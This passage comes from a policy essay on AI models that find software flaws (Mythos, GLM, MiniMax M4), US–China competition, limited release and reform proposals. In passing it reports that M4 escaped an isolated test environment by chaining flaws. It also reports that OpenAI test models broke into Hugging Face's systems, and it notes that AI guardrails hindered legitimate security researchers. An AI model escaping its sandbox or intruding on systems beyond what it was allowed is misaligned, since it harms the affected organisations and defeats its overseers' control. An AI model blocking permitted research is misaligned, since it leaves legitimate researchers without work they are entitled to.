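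Others say the limits are futile because China is catching up. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, suggested that a Chinese model released in June might match Mythos on cybersecurity. If that model was GLM-5.2, the tests don't support this, since it got only half as far as Mythos Preview on the British institute's simulated company network. In Lawfare, Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser make a milder claim that has better support, that export controls can't stop the spread of frontier AI. Security researchers such as Niels Provos are also getting better at finding bugs with open-weight models that trail the frontier, as Lawfare's newsletter notes.

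But a limit that will eventually fail can still delay a rival. In April, China reportedly asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and Anthropic refused, according to *'It's a hurricane warning'*. The request suggests that someone in China thought access was worth having.

William Reinsch, in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, describes officials as trying to avoid both controlling too little, which arms an adversary, and controlling too much, which deprives their own industry of the revenue it needs for its next products. The June directive controlled too much. It sorted users by nationality and took the models away from American defenders too. Limits based on who a user is and what the user does have a better chance of slowing China more than they slow its targets.

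### Does central control weaken China's own defence?

In November, Chang Che argued in the newsletter ChinaTalk that China could suffer more than the United States from the flood of flaws. According to Internetua's summary of his argument, China learned to mobilise people to find and store flaws but is much worse at getting large numbers of them fixed. The American system developed without a plan. In the 1990s, companies often ignored hackers who reported bugs or threatened to sue them, and some hackers published what they had found. Eventually, researchers who wanted money and credit reached agreements with companies that wanted time to make repairs. Che compares the result to the economist Friedrich Hayek's "spontaneous order", in which useful institutions arise from people pursuing their own interests.

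His evidence includes bug bounties, which nine of the ten largest American technology companies pay, compared with six of the ten largest in China. Apple and Google may pay millions of dollars for a critical zero-day, while Tencent, which runs one of China's leading programmes, pays at most $15,000.

Che also points to how slowly China installed the PHP patch, but bounties reward people for finding flaws, not for installing patches that already exist. Old software may also explain much of the delay.

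His point about lawsuits fits the patching problem better. An American company that fails to protect its users risks a class action and a damaged reputation, while in China the state's priorities often outweigh private interests. A hosting company that fears being sued by its customers has a reason to patch on the first day. Nobody seems to have checked this against data on who patched PHP and when.

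China's limits on sharing flaws do more definite harm. If a Chinese firm had found the PHP flaws in August, it could have told PHP's maintainers, but the rules would have barred it from giving Wiz or Cloudflare the details before publication, so it couldn't have taken a full part in the joint response. Chinese firms have also lost access to some of Microsoft's early warnings.

Chinese exporters could also suffer. ChinaTalk's *Does Mythos change cyber risk on Chinese hardware?* predicts that once models like Mythos are common, buyers will assume that every product has flaws and ask what its maker has done about them. A maker will find that question harder to answer if its government discourages the researchers who could help.

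Che is probably right that central control weakens China's defence, but it is uncertain by how much, especially since Chinese researchers kept reporting flaws to Microsoft and Google after 2021.

### Is limited release worth its costs?

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. In an interview with two former US officials, Ben Buchanan (who now advises Anthropic) and Michael Sulmeyer, ChinaTalk described Project Glasswing as an attempt to build a private-sector vulnerabilities equities process. The comparison is apt because Anthropic was deciding who would learn of dangerous flaws first, but unlike the government's board, it also sells the tool.

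Few supporters of limited release expect it to last. In June, *'It's a hurricane warning'* reported an estimate that Beijing would have a model comparable to Mythos within six to twelve months. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, described that time as a hurricane warning, "not a seawall".

The lower end of that range was about right for at least one skill if we count from Mythos's announcement in April. By October, anyone could download GLM-5.3 and use it to write Firefox exploits. Defenders used that time unevenly. Mozilla found hundreds of flaws in Firefox, but by May most of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no patch.

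The slow repairs are also the best argument for having waited to release Mythos Preview widely. If Anthropic had released it to everyone in April, criminals could have searched the same code when almost none of the flaws had patches. A few months of limited access was probably worth the inconvenience to defenders who were left out. This argument weakens once attackers can download a similar model, because the limits then mainly restrict people who obey them.

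Chinese developers have begun to limit what they release too. On 8 December, the state-run *Global Times* reported that MiniMax had removed some abilities from the public version of its new model, M4 (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). MiniMax will supply those abilities to a small set of approved research institutions inside China. In MiniMax's tests, M4 had found and patched serious flaws in widely used open-source code and chained several flaws together to escape from an isolated test environment.

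This is close to a Chinese version of Glasswing that excludes foreign defenders. If other Chinese developers do the same, attackers could have to wait longer for a strong free model. But M4's limits may be weak if users can train the missing skills back into the downloaded weights.

### "One-way transparency"

To China, the American head start is a threat. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" at a conference this year. He warned that if China had no equivalent, its networks would face "one-way transparency", meaning American organisations could use AI to find flaws in Chinese infrastructure but China could not do the same in return. OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment* reports the speech and the two products 360 offered, the flaw-finder Tulongfeng and an automated defence system called Yitianzhen.

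Zhou was selling a remedy for the threat he warned about, but his fear has some basis. According to press reports, the NSA is evaluating how well Mythos can find weaknesses in Chinese networks. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes a Chinese government that promotes open AI abroad but privately fears a closed American model it can't use.

The exposure depends on the software. When Glasswing's partners repair Linux, Chinese servers can install the same patch. But American spies have strong reason to look for flaws in software used mainly in China, and American companies have little reason to fix them. Chinese defenders would have to find those flaws with their own models, which have been improving quickly, so calling the exposure "one-way" is an exaggeration.

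Each side's fear seems to speed up the other in some ways. 360 presents its system as an answer to Mythos, and its founder argues that China must not let the United States alone have such a weapon. In Washington, AEI's commentary used a Chinese model's progress to argue for loosening limits on American models. Each government can then point to the other's response as proof that it was right to worry.

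Fear doesn't explain most of the progress, though. Z.ai and Moonshot would be trying to improve their models' coding skills for commercial reasons even if neither government had any hackers, and those skills also make a model better at hacking. Rivalry probably has more influence on how much agencies spend, which tools companies keep secret and how readily officials accept a rule that slows their own side.

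### Where the positions really disagree

Perlroth's praise for the effect of China's reporting rules and Che's criticism of Chinese control are compatible, because the rules could have given Chinese spies more software flaws to use while leaving Chinese hospitals worse protected. Whether that is an advantage or a failure depends on how much weight one gives to espionage compared with unpatched servers.

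The critics and supporters of limited release disagree more about facts than about values. They need to know how many attackers lacked a good substitute for Mythos between April and October, and how many flaws would have been repaired sooner if every defender had had access to it. With better records, they could make at least rough estimates of both. People would still differ over how to weigh the delay to defenders, such as hospitals, against the delay to attackers, such as spies.

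In OODA Loop, Emilio Iasiello argues that AI favours offence in general. He writes that defenders must patch every critical weakness, while attackers need only one. AI also speeds up the attacker's research more than it speeds up a defender's testing and repairs.

Rebecca Slayton, a Cornell scholar of technology and security, argued in *International Security* in 2017 that there is no general balance between offence and defence in cyberspace. She subtracts the cost of an operation from its value for a particular attacker and a particular defender, then compares the results. The costs depend mainly on how skilfully each organisation manages complicated technology. Her main example is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. She estimates that it very likely cost the attackers far more than the defenders, because precise physical damage takes a lot of preparation.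 She also thinks both sides valued the outcome so highly that neither would have worried much about the cost.

An attacker who finds a flaw may still need to move through the network, avoid detection and understand the target equipment. A cloud company that patches automatically can stop an attack with little extra effort, while a hospital has to test the same patch on its scanners by hand. The same model under the same law can therefore favour defence in one case and attack in the other.

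Slayton wrote before AI agents let attackers buy some of the skill that organisations once had to build, but her account still fits the difficulties defenders face. Zhang (2026), in *The global AI threat has arrived*, likewise attributes attackers' growing advantage to human and organisational bottlenecks in defence. A government that removed those bottlenecks would probably gain more than one that only gave its hackers more freedom.

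### What reforms could do

Most of the main proposals try to free defenders, restrain states or keep strong tools from attackers.

| Proposal | Would bind | Could anyone check compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by default for flaws found by AI | US agencies | Congress and inspectors could, with access to secret records |
| A legal barrier between clearinghouses and offensive units | Gold Eagle's staff, the NSA and Cyber Command | Partly, through logs of who opened each report |
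| A statutory safe harbour for researchers | Prosecutors and private plaintiffs | Yes, in open court |
| Guaranteed access for allied defenders | The Commerce Department and US developers | Yes, allies would notice a cut-off at once |
| Training offensive agents for defence | Developers that accept the conditions | Partly: tests show what an agent can do, but not who uses it later |
| Limits on open-weight releases | Developers in the country that sets the limits | Partly: releases are public, but testers must measure the model first |
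| US–China agreements | The two governments | Only for conduct that the other side can see |

Healey and Daniel want the United States to move beyond the current equities process. One way is disclosure by default, which would require agencies to tell the software's maker about every flaw their AI finds unless a senior official signs an exception. A Linux patch protects American hospitals whatever Beijing does, so disclosure would still help the United States if Chinese agencies kept the flaws they found. Capacity is a more serious problem than this imbalance, since a thousand reports from the NSA would overwhelm the few volunteers who maintain PHP. Agencies would also need to send tested patches, starting with those for the most dangerous flaws.

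Companies might trust the Gold Eagle clearinghouse more if the law barred military hackers from using the flaws that companies report. The best objection is that those hackers are very good at judging which flaws are dangerous. The law could let them advise on a report but forbid them to use the flaw until the product's maker has released a patch. A breach would still be hard to prove, because the NSA's own models might have found the same flaw. A similar barrier between China's industry ministry and its intelligence service would be valuable, but outsiders could not check it.

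Congress could create a safe harbour for researchers by turning the Justice Department's policy on good-faith research into a statute and extending it to civil suits and state charges. Criminals would try to claim its protection, and a careless operator's AI agent could accidentally do real damage. To limit these risks, lawmakers could require researchers to keep logs, stay within agreed systems and report promptly. This is probably the easiest reform on the list. It wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, because American developers' filters, not prosecutors, were the obstacle. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* describes the same obstacle for other legitimate researchers, so developers would also need to give fuller access to people who meet the legal conditions.

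Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the June directive shut out cyber defenders from partner countries. A written guarantee of access could cover each ally's national response team and the operators of its power grids and hospitals. Each extra user adds an account that a spy could steal, which is a good reason to keep the list short. A president could still break the guarantee in a crisis, so allies would be unwise to give up their reserve models in exchange for it.

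Defenders could use agents trained for break-ins to test their own networks before a real attacker does. MiniMax got some of this benefit when M4 attacked the company's infrastructure during testing, which led the company to strengthen its defences. The best objection is that anyone who steals such an agent gets a weapon. However, ordinary frontier models already have much of this skill, so refusing to train specialised agents would remove only part of the danger. Developers should at least keep these agents' weights closed and isolate them better than OpenAI managed in July.

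*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) finds gaps in how current rules, notably the EU's AI Act, deal with the cyber risks of models that anyone can download. An American limit on open weights would not cover the strongest such models, which are Chinese, and a ban on using them would take tools away from defenders such as Hugging Face.

Beijing could do much more. Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang predicted in June that China would have a model matching Mythos by the end of the year. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether Xi Jinping will respond by licensing such models, locking them down or letting developers release them. MiniMax's limits on M4 and DeepSeek's new policy of stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models suggest a move towards caution, though Chinese agencies could presumably still get the full versions.

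### Where the US–China talks stand

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They have announced no limits on how either side finds, keeps or uses software flaws.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. The proposal did not cover American controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Later that week, during Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their two statements, which match closely except that the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications,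 according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he also expected the countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

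Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump had been reluctant to add any in September. It's still unclear what the guardrails will require. The United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the meeting.

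A broader deal on software flaws would be very hard to check, because outsiders can't tell an agency that is hiding a Windows flaw from one that hasn't found it. Promises about visible conduct, such as keeping AI agents out of hospital networks, are more realistic, although each side would still have to work out who was behind an attack.

The alert channel may be useful because both governments worry about AI agents that act on their own. Such agents "would rank very high" among Beijing's concerns, according to Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026). If OpenAI's test models had broken into Alibaba instead of Hugging Face in July, Chinese officials would have seen an American company's systems exploit a previously unknown flaw, and might well have taken the intrusion for an attack by the US government. A quick call from Washington could have explained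 what had happened, but Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe it, since a spy agency caught in a real attack could also blame a runaway AI.
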